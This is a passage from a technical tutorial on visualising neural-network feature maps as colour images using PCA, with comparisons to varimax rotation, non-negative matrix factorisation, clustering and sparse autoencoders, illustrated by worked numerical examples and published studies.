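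A user can enlarge the photograph instead of moving to an earlier layer. Oquab and colleagues note that small objects disappear at low resolution, and they ended DINOv2's training with a short period on images of 518 by 518 pixels. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, an image of that size gives a 37 by 37 grid, while an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a 16 by 16 grid. VGG16's convolutional layers also accept larger images, and doubling the width and height of the image doubles the grid in each direction. Objects then appear larger than they usually did in training, which can change the activations, so the user should check that the main colour regions stay the same.

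### From scores to colours

Scaling the features before PCA can change the result. Variance depends on the size of the activations, so a single channel with very large values can almost entirely determine the first component. Knobel and colleagues normalise the features before applying PCA. A common way to do this is to divide each channel by its standard deviation, which gives all channels equal variance but also amplifies channels that contain little except noise.

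The next choice is how to rescale the PCA scores. In the four-position example, stretching each component separately gave four strong colours. A shared scale instead uses the lowest and highest scores across all three components, here $-3\sqrt2$ and $3\sqrt2$.

| Position | Each component stretched | One common scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0.67, 0.62) |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0.33, 0.38) |
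| 3 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.67, 0.38) |
| 4 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.33, 0.62) |

With the common scale, two positions get shades with full red, and the other two get a dull green and a dull blue with no red. The activations form the same two groups. Positions 1 and 2 are about 3.5 apart in channel space, as are positions 3 and 4, while positions in different groups are 8.7 or 8.9 apart. A common scale keeps these proportions in the red, green and blue values. Separate stretching puts all six pairs exactly the same distance apart, about 1.41, so the two groups disappear.

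Stretching is still useful for finding weak distinctions, which a common scale can make too faint to see. Its typical fault is bright speckle from a component that explains very little variance, so each component's explained variance should accompany the image. With a common scale, an image that varies almost only in red may mean that the other components are too faint to see.

Both rules are sensitive to extreme values. Suppose the scores on one component lie between −4 and 4, except for a single position at 40. Stretching from the lowest to the highest value squeezes all the other positions into the range from 0 to 0.18, and the component almost disappears from the image. Knobel and colleagues avoid this by scaling each component from its 1st to its 99th percentile and clipping values outside that range. In a batch of 1,176 positions, this clips about 12 at each end. A small object with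 extreme scores remains visible, but differences within it may disappear because all its positions receive the same limiting value.

Knobel and colleagues compute the percentiles from all the frames in the fit, so equal scores have equal colours in every frame. If each image used its own limits, colours would not be comparable between images, even with a shared basis. The formula in the PFV paper applies an undefined "normalise" step to one photograph at a time, so anyone who implements it has to take the limits from the whole batch to keep the colours consistent. For maps of prediction error, Knobel and colleagues use a single 99th-percentile scale across all the maps they compare, because these maps are meant to show how large the values are.

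The colour assigned to zero matters, particularly with activation weighting, which moves weak regions towards a score of zero. Suppose the scores run from −2 to 8 on the first component, −5 to 5 on the second and −8 to 2 on the third. Stretching each component separately to the range from 0 to 1 turns zero into (0.2, 0.5, 0.8), a clear blue, so a region that the weighting should have dimmed looks like a feature. Dividing each component by its largest absolute value and then mapping the range from −1 to 1 onto 0 to 1 makes zero a neutral grey.

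Any of these rules can alter the distances between positions, so measurements should use the original scores. *vividRGB* stretches and clips only the three components it displays, and it groups the patches by 16 scores that are neither stretched nor clipped.

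## What the colours mean and what they do not

If two positions in an unweighted colour image have clearly different colours, their activations differ along at least one of the three displayed components. A position's colour depends only on its three scores, and its scores depend only on its activations, so equal activations cannot produce different colours. This also holds across images if they share one basis and one colour scale. However, two positions with the same colour may have very different activations.

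### What equal colours can hide

Principal components are at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance between two positions in channel space. With $d_{p,i}$ as the score of position $p$ on component $i$,

$$\|x_p-x_q\|^2=\sum_{i}(d_{p,i}-d_{q,i})^2$$

The colour image contains only the first three terms of this sum. Since no term can be negative, a distance computed from the image can be too small but never too large. The other terms can be large even when the first three are zero.

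Suppose the layer in the four-position example had a fourth channel, and each position appeared twice, once with an activation of 0 in the new channel and once with 1. The new channel varies independently of the others and forms its own component. The squared singular values are 144, 16, 8 and 2, so the new component comes fourth, with 1.2% of the variance. The image shows only the first three components, so both positions in each pair have the same colour. Those three components explain 98.8% of the variance, but a later layer's output could still depend mainly on the fourth channel if the layer gives that channel a large weight.

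Szandała relied on equal colours to interpret a batch of four photographs, some of black widow spiders. The red marks under the spider's abdomen, which biologists consider its most distinctive feature, had no colour of their own in the PRISM image, so Szandała concluded that VGG16 does not distinguish them. But the marks cover few positions and contribute little variance, so a fourth or later component may represent them. They may also be smaller than one cell of the grid. Displaying the later components, or refitting PCA to close-ups of the abdomen, would test the conclusion better.

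Two regions can also have similar colours in one batch and different colours in another. Szandała and Maciejewski compared a coyote and a timber wolf in increasingly tight crops. In images of the whole animals and their heads, the colours differed around the eyes and ears. In crops of the upper head, the ears had similar colours and only the eyes still differed. The new crops may have changed the components, or the enlargement may have changed the activations. Either way, the similar colours in the upper-head crops do not show that the network represents the two animals' ears alike.

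Enlarging the grid by interpolation mixes the scores of neighbouring cells, so a strip of dark yellow appears on the border between a red region and a green one. The same yellow may mark a real region elsewhere in the image. The original grid shows whether any position actually has that colour.

### Forty-eight versions of the same image

Since either sign of a component is equally valid, three components allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of signs. The three components can also go to red, green and blue in 6 different orders, so the same scores give 48 equally valid images. Two changes to the four-position example show the effect:

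| Position | Original | First component flipped | First and second components swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | white | cyan | white |
| 2 | red | black | green |
| 3 | green | yellow | red |
| 4 | blue | magenta | blue |

The activations are the same in all three versions, and so are the distances between the red, green and blue values if the scaling treats both ends of each component alike. Only the names of the colours change, so "red means dog" applies only to one particular image.

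In two PRISM images of wolves and a coyote, the main difference between the species is around the mouth. Szandała describes the distinguishing patch as aquamarine in one image, but it is black in the example in Szandała and Maciejewski's software instructions. The paper used VGG16 and the example code uses VGG11, so more than the signs of the principal components may have changed. Still, a reader who had learned what aquamarine meant in the first image could not apply that to the second.

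Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, explain that software sets each component's sign as a by-product of keeping the calculation numerically stable. The sign therefore has no meaning for the data. Two standard routines in MATLAB, a program for numerical computing, gave opposite signs to three of the four components of the same small matrix. One of the routines has a random element, so its signs may differ between runs on the same matrix.

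Small changes to the data can also flip a component's sign. Bro and colleagues repeatedly drew 200 face photographs at random from a set of 265 and displayed the first three components as pictures. Between runs, the second component, and occasionally the third, turned into its photographic negative. Adding or removing one photograph could likewise invert a colour in a PFV image.

A simple remedy is to make the largest weight in each component positive. This usually gives the same sign every time, but Bro and colleagues consider it ad hoc because it does not make the sign meaningful. It also fails when the two largest weights are equal in size and opposite in sign, as in the second component of the four-position example, $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$.

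Bro and colleagues' own rule points each component in the direction where most of the data lie. It adds up the squared scores, giving each square the sign of its score, and flips the component if the total is negative. PCA centres the data first, so the two sides may balance, as in the four-position example, where this total is zero for all three components. Bro and colleagues therefore compute a second total from the component's channel weights and use the sign of whichever total is larger in size. This determines the signs of the first and third components in the example, but not of the second, whose two weights cancel.

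Another approach is to use outside information to interpret a component's sign. Morreale, Aigerman and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Semantic Surface Maps*, match corresponding parts of two 3D shapes by comparing DINOv2 features of rendered pictures. They use the first component to separate each object from its background, but its sign is random. They identify the object as the side that agrees with the attention mask from the network's last layer, a map of the patches that the layer weights most heavily. This gives the sign a meaning only if the component separates object from background.

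VGG16 has no attention mask that could be used to choose the components' signs, but a user can instead pick a reference position, such as one on a dog's head, and flip every component on which that position has a negative score. This works for all three components if none of the reference scores is close to zero. It does not help when two components have nearly equal variances, because their directions may then change as well as their signs.

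Choosing among the 48 versions is harmless for exploring one image but can affect a comparison between networks, such as the one in *DINOv3*.

### The two ends of a component

A component is a contrast, and both of its ends can mark strong activity. The red in a colour image therefore does not measure the amount of a single feature, and a position with no red may still be strongly active. In the four-position example, the second component sets the green value and measures how much the first channel exceeds the second. Position 2 has no green, yet its activation of 8 in the second channel is the highest in that channel, so a user who looked only for bright green would miss it.

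Grey is just as easy to misread. If the scaling maps a score of zero to the middle of the range, mid-grey marks a position whose activations are average along the three displayed components. In the example, the average activations are (4, 4, 1), half the maximum in each channel. A position with these activations would be mid-grey even though all three channels are moderately active.

With the existing mean and components, a position with activations of (0, 0, 0) would have scores of about −5.7, 0 and −1. After stretching and clipping, its colour would be (0, 0.5, 0), a dark green. So in this image, dark green means no activity and grey means moderate activity. Another image could show these two conditions in different colours.

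Activation weighting also makes colours greyer where the earlier layers are weakly active. Suppose the same activations as at position 2 occurred in two places, a detailed part of the photograph with a weight of 1 and a smooth part with a weight of 0.2. If each component is scaled so that zero becomes grey, the first place is pure red and the second is a reddish grey, (0.6, 0.4, 0.4). Different colours in a weighted image therefore do not always mean different activations in the decomposed layer.

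A tree trunk between two wolves loses its colour in a PRISM image, from which Szandała concluded that the network "clearly ignores" it. The trunk may have little influence on the classification, but it would also lose its colour if the earlier layers responded weakly to it, or if its activations in the last layer were close to the batch average.

### Whether each colour stands for one feature

Szandała states that each colour in a PRISM image corresponds "to a single feature identified by network", but only within the given batch. Szandała and Maciejewski repeat the claim without proposing a way to test it. The claim fails for white in the four-position example, where white marks a high score on all three components and no single component or channel corresponds to it.

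The claim also requires a definite number of colours, but scores vary continuously. To group photographs by their PRISM colours, Szandała and Maciejewski first had to reduce the colours to a limited set of tints. Their software does the same when it displays only the features that all images in a batch share, or only those unique to some of them. Two levels each of red, green and blue give 8 possible tints, and four levels give 64. Two levels with a cut at 0.5 would separate red values of 0.49 and 0.51 but treat 0.51 and 0.99 as the same. The number of shared features therefore depends partly on a setting that has nothing to do with the network.

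If the positions in a batch form up to four compact groups, such as dogs, cats, grass and sky, three components can represent the distances between the groups almost perfectly, because the averages of four groups span at most three dimensions. Each group then has its own colour, as long as the scaling doesn't clip the differences away. With more groups, some of the differences may lie outside the three displayed components.

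Bakken and colleagues analysed one photograph from each of the 20 classes of Pascal VOC together and reported that three components gave "only a coarse indication" of which photographs contained similar features. Even in a batch with few groups, a colour identifies a group of similar activations, which the network may have computed from several features at once.

### Reporting the explained variance

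The colours do not show how much variation the image leaves out, which is another reason to report each component's explained variance. Bakken and colleagues do not report it for their images.

The three components' shares of the variance are more useful than their sum. Shares of 42%, 4% and 2% add up to 48%, as do three shares of 16%. In the first case, the image essentially has one strong contrast, although stretching the colour channels would make the other two look just as strong. In the second, all three colours describe equally large differences.

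Published results often give the number of components needed to reach 90% of the variance, but this count only loosely constrains how much a three-colour image captures. *See Less, Drive Better* measured the variance curve of image features from BLIP2, a network that links images and language, and averaged it over 10,000 driving frames. It took 17 of 64 components to reach 90%. Since no component explains more than the one before it, the first three must explain at least 3/17 of that 90%, or about 16% of the variance, and at most about 87%. The count fits any total in this range, so the three shares have to be reported directly. BLIP2 is also a transformer, so its curve is weak evidence about the last convolutional layer of VGG16.

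Later components can contain visible structure too. *DINO-Tok* rebuilt photographs from selected channels of DINO's features, ranked by PCA. The top 192 of 768 preserved the objects and their structure, while the lowest 192 produced blurry noise. This suggests that many of the lowest-ranked channels can safely be ignored, but a three-colour image also omits 189 of the top 192. The experiment does not show how much the top three alone would preserve.

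A high share for the whole batch may still hide a badly represented region, because a small object adds little to the total variance. For each position, a user can calculate the hidden fraction of its distance from the average:

$$h_p=1-\frac{d_{p,1}^2+d_{p,2}^2+d_{p,3}^2}{\|x_p-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

This number is 0 if the three components describe the position completely and 1 if they capture none of its difference from the average. Displayed as a grey image beside the colours, it shows where equal colours are least reliable. The number can be high at positions that barely differ from the average, so the squared distance in the denominator is worth checking too.

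### How people see the colours

Equal steps in red, green and blue do not look equally large. On a standard screen, full green has more than three times the luminance (light intensity adjusted for the sensitivity of the human eye) of full red and about ten times that of full blue. People also see fine detail less well in blue. The component assigned to green therefore tends to dominate the image's pattern of light and dark, and detail in the blue component is easily lost. The distances between colour values are the same in all 48 versions, but some versions make a given boundary much easier to see than others.

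About one man in twelve of northern European descent, and far fewer women, has difficulty telling some reds from greens. PFV and PRISM use red and green for the two components with the most variance. Pure red and pure green still differ in brightness, but a bright red and a darker green can look almost the same to these readers. Flipping the first component in the four-position example would help, because cyan, black, yellow and magenta differ clearly in brightness or in how much blue they contain.

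CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look roughly equal, offers a more systematic solution. It describes a colour by its lightness $L$, from 0 to 100, its place $a$ between green and red, and its place $b$ between blue and yellow. One could set

$$L=50+k\,d_1,\qquad b=k\,d_2,\qquad a=k\,d_3$$

with the same factor $k$ for all three scores. The strongest component then controls lightness, which almost everyone can see, and the weakest controls the difference between red and green. Screens can display only part of CIELAB, so $k$ has to be small enough for the most extreme scores, and the image may look pale. The signs also remain arbitrary.

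Three separate grey images, one per component, are a simpler check and avoid the problem of red and green. The reader also doesn't have to work out that a particular brown means a fairly high first score, a middling second and a low third. Szandała and Maciejewski's software can already split its output into separate red, green and blue images, which a user can convert to grey. The user can label each panel with its explained variance and, since the panels don't have to share three colours, add panels for the fourth, fifth and sixth components.

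## Telling overlapping features apart

Two features can overlap in a colour image in three ways. They may lie in the same grid cell, as when a dog's ear and the grass behind it fall within one square of 16 by 16 pixels. They may activate some of the same channels. Or their activations may differ only along a component that the image leaves out, so that both features appear in the same colour.

Enlarging the photograph can partly separate features that share a cell, and displaying later components can separate features that share only a colour. Neither method helps when the components combine the two features, which can happen even if the features share no channels.

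### How a principal component combines two features

Suppose a layer has two channels. Feature A activates only the first and feature B only the second. The batch has three positions, one with A, one with B and one with both.

| Position | Activations | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | (4, 0) | 2.83 | −0.94 |
| B only | (0, 4) | −2.83 | −0.94 |
| Both | (4, 4) | 0 | 1.89 |
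| Neither (not in the batch) | (0, 0) | 0 | −3.77 |

The first component measures A minus B and explains 75% of the variance. The position with both features scores 0 on it because the two cancel. A position with neither feature, projected onto the same components, also scores 0. These two positions would look identical in a grey image of the first component, although one has the strongest activity in the example and the other has none. Only the second component, A plus B, separates them: the position with both features scores 1.89 and the position with neither scores −3.77.

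If a layer has only two channels, a colour image can show both principal components without losing information. In a layer with 512 channels, the first three components may include the difference between two features but not their sum.

Which combination comes first depends on how often the features occur together. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the fractions of positions that contain each feature, and $p_{AB}$ the fraction that contain both. Because each feature adds an activation of 4 wherever it occurs, the covariance of the two channels is

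$$16\,(p_{AB}-p_A\,p_B)$$

If A and B are equally common and this covariance is not zero, the components are their sum and their difference. The sum comes first when the features occur together more often than chance, and the difference comes first when they occur together less often. In the example, the features occur together in a third of the positions, while chance would give four ninths, so the difference comes first. The components therefore depend partly on which things appeared together in these photographs. Two features that the network computes separately can end up in one component because the batch shows dogs mostly on grass.

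### Components with nearly equal variance

If the batch also includes the position with neither feature, the average becomes (2, 2). The covariance is zero because A and B occur together exactly as often as they would by chance. The four points form a square around their average, with the same variance in every direction, so any two directions at right angles are equally valid principal components, including the two channels and the two diagonals. The pair that PCA returns depends on rounding and on the software.

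Exact ties are rare in real activations, but near ties cause similar problems. If 26 of the 100 positions in a batch contain both features, 26 contain neither, 24 contain only A and 24 contain only B, the first component is A plus B and accounts for 52% of the variance. If 24 contain both, 24 contain neither, 26 contain only A and 26 contain only B, the first component is A minus B, also with 52%. Red therefore means something completely different in the colour images of two very similar batches.

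When two neighbouring components have similar shares of the variance, a useful check is to fit PCA separately to two random halves of the photographs. If a component from one half resembles a mixture of two components from the other, the user shouldn't interpret those two components separately. The plane they span and the distances between positions within it may still be stable.

### Refitting on fewer positions

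The simplest remedy is to refit PCA on only the positions that are hard to interpret, as in the two-stage method for removing the background, and leave the other positions grey. Suppose the user selects the two positions that contain A, with activations (4, 0) and (4, 4). A is constant across both, so it contributes no variance, and the only component is B.

The same property is a weakness when the user wants to find what the images have in common. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that PCA may rank a dog's head as unimportant to the class "dog" if it appears in every example. So if refitting makes a feature disappear from the colours, the feature may be present everywhere in the selection.

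If refitting at the same layer isn't enough, the user can move to an earlier one. A classifier's late layers tend to merge activations from images of the same class, so two features may no longer be distinct there. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach. It cuts the images of a class into crops and decomposes the crops' activations in a late layer. To divide a component that is hard to understand, it takes the 10% of crops in which that component is strongest and decomposes their activations in an earlier layer. *CRAFT* uses non-negative matrix factorisation for both steps, but the selection would work with PCA too. In a colour image, the user would have to transfer the selected region to the earlier layer's finer grid.

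### Rotating the components

Another remedy keeps the positions and changes the axes. Within the space that the leading components span, the user can turn the axes without losing any of the variance. Varimax is a rule for choosing the rotation. It looks for axes that each have large weights on a few channels and weights near zero on the rest. With $\ell_{ij}$ as the weight of channel $i$ on rotated axis $j$, and $c$ channels, it maximises

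$$\sum_j\left[\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \ell_{ij}^4-\Bigl(\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \ell_{ij}^2\Bigr)^2\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the variance of the squared weights on one axis. For the diagonals in the example, both squared weights are 0.5, so the variance is zero. Turning the axes by 45 degrees aligns them with A and B and makes the squared weights 1 and 0, which gives the largest possible variance. The position with both features now scores 1.33 on each axis, and the position with neither scores −2.67 on each. Varimax also determines the axes in the example with four positions, because it leads to A and B from any starting pair.

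*vividRGB* applies this method to features from DINOv3. The software computes 16 principal components for each photograph, rotates all 16 and shows the first three rotated axes as red, green and blue. Rotating all 16 can add information that the first three principal components lack, whereas rotating only those three would redistribute the same information among the colours. Rotation also spreads the variance over the axes, so the first three may not be the ones that explain the most variance. A user should sort the axes by variance before choosing three, and report how much variance those three explain.

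Varimax works in the example because each feature has its own channel. It may work less well for a feature made up of moderate activity in fifty channels, because it rotates the axes towards having only a few large weights each. The rotated axes also remain at right angles, so they cannot match two features whose patterns share channels.

### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) drops the right angles and adds a different restriction. It approximates the activations at each position as a sum of a few patterns, called factors, and allows no negative numbers in the patterns or in their amounts. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, applied it to the feature maps of convolutional networks. If $M$ is the matrix of activations, with one row per position and without subtracting the mean, the method looks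 for

$$\min_{H\ge 0,\;W\ge 0}\ \|M-HW\|_F^2$$

The double bars with the subscript $F$ and the square mean the sum of all squared entries. $W$ has $k$ rows, each listing one factor's weight on every channel. $H$ has one row per position, listing how much of each factor that position contains. The user chooses $k$.

In the example, NMF with two factors gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are A and B. The position with only A contains 4 of the first factor and none of the second, and the position with both features contains 4 of each. Adding the position with neither feature doesn't change the factors, because it contains zero of both.

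Sums of two non-negative factors lie in a wedge that starts at zero activity and has the factors as its edges. The wedge must contain every position in the data. A position at (4, 0) lies on the boundary of the region where activations are not negative, so one edge must pass through it, and the position at (0, 4) fixes the other edge in the same way. Unlike PCA, this factorisation doesn't use the average, so how often the features occur together doesn't affect the exact solution, as long as each also occurs alone.

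The same reasoning works for features that share channels. Suppose a layer has three channels, and features A and B have the patterns (4, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 4). The position with both features has activations of (4, 4, 4). PCA gives the first channel minus the third as its first component and the sum of all three channels as its second. NMF recovers the two original patterns, which are about 78 degrees apart and so could not both be principal components.

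### When NMF has more than one answer

NMF doesn't always have a unique solution. One trivial ambiguity is scale, because doubling a factor and halving its amounts leaves the product the same. Scaling every row of $W$ to length one fixes this. The order of the factors is also arbitrary.

A more serious problem arises when each feature activates every channel. If the patterns are changed to (4, 2) for A and (2, 4) for B, the position with both has activations of (6, 6). The two patterns reproduce the data exactly, but so do the separate channels (1, 0) and (0, 1). With the channels as factors, both heat maps show activity at a position that contains only A. For two features, the answer is unique only if each uses a channel that the other doesn't.

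It also requires positions that contain each feature alone. If some positions in the batch have A alone, at (4, 0), and others have both features, at (4, 4), but none have B alone, the second factor can be B, "A and B together", or anything between them. Adding photographs with B alone would resolve this, but more computing would not.

Even a unique best answer may be hard to find. Collins and colleagues use multiplicative updates, which start with positive numbers in both matrices and alternate between two steps:

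$$H\leftarrow H\circ\frac{MW^{\top}}{HWW^{\top}},\qquad W\leftarrow W\circ\frac{H^{\top}M}{H^{\top}HW}$$

The multiplications and divisions apply entry by entry. All the ratios are non-negative, so no entry can become negative. No step increases the error, but the process can stop at a solution that small changes can't improve, even though a better one exists. Running it from several random starts and keeping the result with the lowest error reduces this risk. If several runs reach almost the same error with different factors, the data don't determine the factors.

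### Deep Feature Factorization

Collins and colleagues call their complete method Deep Feature Factorization (DFF). After the factorisation, they reshape each column of $H$ back into the grid, which gives one heat map per factor for every photograph. They then enlarge the maps by bilinear interpolation.

```
M = flattened feature maps, not centred    # 1176 x 512 for six photographs
H, W = nmf(M, k)
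for each factor j:
    n = length of row j of W
    divide row j of W by n
    multiply column j of H by n
maps = columns of H put back in their places   # k maps of 14 x 14 per photograph
```

Each factor has its own map, so there can be more than three factors. With three or fewer, the user can also combine the maps into a colour image that is easier to read than one from PCA. If A is shown in red and B in green, positions with both are yellow and positions with neither are black.

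Collins and colleagues applied DFF to the last convolutional layer of VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG16. For photographs of a gymnast on a beam, one factor covered most of her body. With two factors, DFF separated her midsection from her limbs. With three, it also separated her arms from her legs, and the fourth factor marked the beam. The factors for arms and legs followed her limbs through different poses, although NMF used no labels for any of these parts.

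The two-feature example has the same kind of hierarchy. With one factor, NMF gives equal weight to both channels, so the map covers A and B together and is twice as strong where they coincide. With two factors, it separates A and B. A user can therefore start with one factor and add more until the new maps stop being useful. Collins and colleagues warn, however, that a single factor may cover the background instead of the main object.

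To measure the results, they used iCoseg, a collection of photograph sets that each show a common object, and labelled the parts in five of the sets. The measure is intersection over union, the area that a factor's mask shares with the true region as a percentage of the area that either of them covers. These are the scores for the whole object with one factor, beside the best score of three earlier methods made for this task:

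| Photograph set | DFF | DFF with refined edges | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants | 65 | 76 | 75 |
| Taj Mahal | 41 | 51 | 91 |
| Pyramids | 57 | 70 | 57 |
| Gymnast | 43 | 52 | 94 |
| Statue of Liberty | 49 | 62 | 94 |

Collins and colleagues consider their results comparable to the earlier ones. That is fair for the elephants and pyramids, but DFF scores far lower on the other three sets. Its scores for parts are lower still. With three factors, it scored 38 for the gymnast's torso and waist, 33 for her legs, and 22 for her arms and head.

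The low scores are partly due to how they made the masks. For each factor, they kept the pixels at or above the 75th percentile of its heat maps, normally about a quarter of all pixels in the set. An arm that covers 5% of the pixels can therefore score at most about 20, even if the heat map is centred on it perfectly. The scores show that DFF draws poor outlines, but they are weaker evidence about whether its factors correspond to real parts.

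The best number of factors on iCoseg was between three and five, depending partly on how finely people had labelled the parts. With three factors on photographs of motorcycles from another collection, two matched the label "wheel". In the heat maps, one covered the top of the wheel and the other the bottom. With four factors, one marked people, who appear in 60% of the photographs. Extra factors can therefore split a part that a user considers whole or reveal a second kind of object.

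To add photographs later, a user can keep $W$ fixed and find only the new amounts. *CRAFT* does this by non-negative least squares, which finds the non-negative amounts that best rebuild each new row of activations. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) uses a shortcut, multiplying the new activations by the factors. For features that share channels, the shortcut brings back some of the overlap. In the three-channel example, with both factors scaled to length one, a position with only A would appear to contain a fifth as much of B as of A, whereas non-negative least squares correctly gives zero for B.

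### Clustering the positions

Clustering gives each position a single label. K-means, the most common method, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns every position to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of the positions assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It can use the original activations or many component scores, so it isn't limited to the three components that colour channels can show. The result is easy to display because each group has one flat colour.

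Clustering gives each position a single label, which cannot describe an overlap. In the two-feature example with three clusters, the position with both features forms its own group, and nothing in the result links that group to A or B. With two clusters, the position joins either A or B, and both solutions are equally good. So clustering can group similar positions, but it cannot identify the features in a mixed position.

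Choosing the number of clusters is another difficulty. *vividRGB* groups positions with Gaussian mixture models, which describe each cluster as a cloud with its own shape, and selects the number of clusters, up to a maximum of 12, by a rule that penalises complexity. For the ordinary DINOv3 features, the result was 12 in all five photographs shown, so the limit rather than the data may have determined the number.

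### How the methods compare in tests

In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020), Zhang, Madumal and colleagues tested whether people can understand the directions that PCA, NMF and clustering produce. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and 157 completed the study. Each participant saw results from only one method and one of three combinations of network and image collection. In each trial, the participant saw a photograph with one region highlighted, beside five directions illustrated by example images, and had to pick the direction that matched the region. Participants practised on five photographs and were then tested on 15. The analysis excluded anyone who scored below 20%, the score expected from guessing.

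| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

Participants were more accurate with NMF than with PCA in all three cases (p < 0.001). They were significantly more accurate with clustering than with PCA only for ResNet-50; the difference for Inception-V3 was not significant (p = 0.754). NMF was significantly better than clustering only for Inception-V3. On ImageNet, participants who used PCA were about as confident as the others even though most of their answers were wrong, so people's confidence that they understand a component is weak evidence that they do.

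The study tested single directions, not three-colour images. It illustrated each direction with its highest-scoring images. This suits an NMF factor, where a high score means more of something is present, but it shows only one end of a principal component. People might do better with PCA if they saw both ends. The results support NMF for naming individual features, but they don't show that people misread regions in a colour image equally often.

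Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared the same three methods by calculation. They used the second-to-last layer of three networks (EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2) and averaged the results over ten ImageNet classes. The ranges in the table cover the three networks.

| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | 0.54 to 0.73 | 0.66 to 0.84 | 0.57 to 0.75 |
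| Share of amounts that are zero | 0 | 0.95 | 0.44 to 0.68 |
| Difference between subsets of the data | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.14 to 0.17 |

PCA rebuilds the activations best, but only slightly better than NMF. With NMF, about half or more of the factor amounts are zero, so a typical image contains only some of the factors, whereas PCA gives every image some amount of every component.

For the last row, Fel, Boutin and colleagues extracted directions from different subsets of 1,000 images, matched the most similar ones and measured how far apart they were. PCA has no random start, so its poor result must come from the changing data. Nearly equal variances are one likely cause. The measure also puts PCA at a disadvantage in two ways. The matching allows for a change in the order of the directions, but they describe no correction for sign. Without one, a component with its sign reversed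 would count as completely different. Also, two directions without negative weights are at most 90 degrees apart, so even unrelated NMF factors look somewhat similar. PCA is probably less stable than NMF on these data, but by less than the measured difference.

### What PCA does better

For a given number of components, PCA gives the smallest squared error on centred data of any method that adds up fixed patterns (the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem). In the example with three positions, one component plus the mean leaves a squared error of 5.33 and one NMF factor leaves 16, though the mean gives PCA an extra pattern. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues found the same order in practice when they replaced a layer's activations with rebuilt ones and checked how often the network's predictions stayed the same. PCA preserved the predictions best, with NMF close behind when there were few factors and further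 behind when there were many.

Adding a principal component also leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so a user can look at three components, then a fourth and a fifth, without reinterpreting the first three. In NMF, adding a factor can change all the others, as when the single factor for the gymnast's body split into midsection and limbs.

PCA also accepts negative activations. NMF suits networks without them, such as VGG16, but features from vision transformers such as DINOv2 can have either sign. Mikriukov and colleagues set negative activations to zero before applying NMF, which discards any information they carried. Semi-NMF avoids this by requiring only the amounts to be non-negative. Its patterns can have either sign, so they can cancel one another, unlike those in NMF.

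PCA is therefore a sensible choice for a first look at a batch. It's fast, and an exact calculation gives the same answer every time, apart from the components' signs and any ties in variance. NMF is better for naming the features at a particular position, provided the layer's activations are non-negative and several runs agree.

### Sparse autoencoders for many features

A large network may have thousands of features, far more than a few factors can describe. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each position's activations from a few of them. In a common version, TopK, the autoencoder calculates an amount for every direction, keeps a fixed number of the largest amounts and sets the rest to zero. A colour image can't show thousands of directions, but the user can pick a position whose colour is unclear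 and list the few directions active there.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained such dictionaries on DINOv2 and other networks, using about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. In one dictionary of 16,000 directions, one direction responded to the shadows of dogs and another to barbers but not to their customers. These are selected examples, so they don't indicate how many of the 16,000 are as clear.

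Training starts from random numbers, and the paper reports that two runs on the same data can produce very different dictionaries. For TopK on DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between matched directions was 0.54, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries. To reduce this variation, the paper proposes the archetypal autoencoder, which builds each direction as a weighted average of cluster centres from the data. A relaxed version also allows small deviations from those averages. Its similarity between runs was 0.93, about the same as for semi-NMF, but it explained 89% of the variance, against 67%.

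Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute the reason for this stability. In the archetypal method, every run begins with the same cluster centres as its dictionary, so two runs may agree at the end simply because neither moved far. To test this, they trained pairs of autoencoders on DINOv2 features of rabbit photographs and measured the distance between the two dictionaries. The distance was 0.433 for ordinary autoencoders with random starts, 0.243 for archetypal ones, and 0.068 for ordinary ones that both started from the same cluster centres. Sharing a start thus produced more agreement than the archetypal method did, without that method's restriction.

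They also trained archetypal autoencoders from different starting dictionaries, this time on activations from a language model. The distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training, whereas the distance for ordinary autoencoders reached 0.17. In this test, the restriction made the runs converge on a common solution more slowly.

The objection is convincing against the original experiment, which didn't separate the effect of the restriction from that of the shared start. It doesn't prove that the restriction never helps, because Brzozowski and Chung used only one class of photographs for the vision test, tested different starting dictionaries only on a language model, and didn't try other training settings. Until someone repeats the test of different starting dictionaries on a wide range of images, the safest procedure is to train several autoencoders from different random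 starts and rely only on directions that appear in most of them. A shared start still helps keep labels consistent between runs, but agreement between such runs is not evidence that the network itself uses those features.

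## Using the image to find errors and predict transfer

Bakken and colleagues proposed using PFV to find the part of a photograph that led a network to misclassify it, and to predict how well the network's features will suit a new collection of images. Szandała and Maciejewski used PRISM to look for the feature a network uses to distinguish two similar animals, and for classes it is likely to confuse. All of these experiments used few images, and most lack a simple test that could have confirmed the conclusion.

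### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

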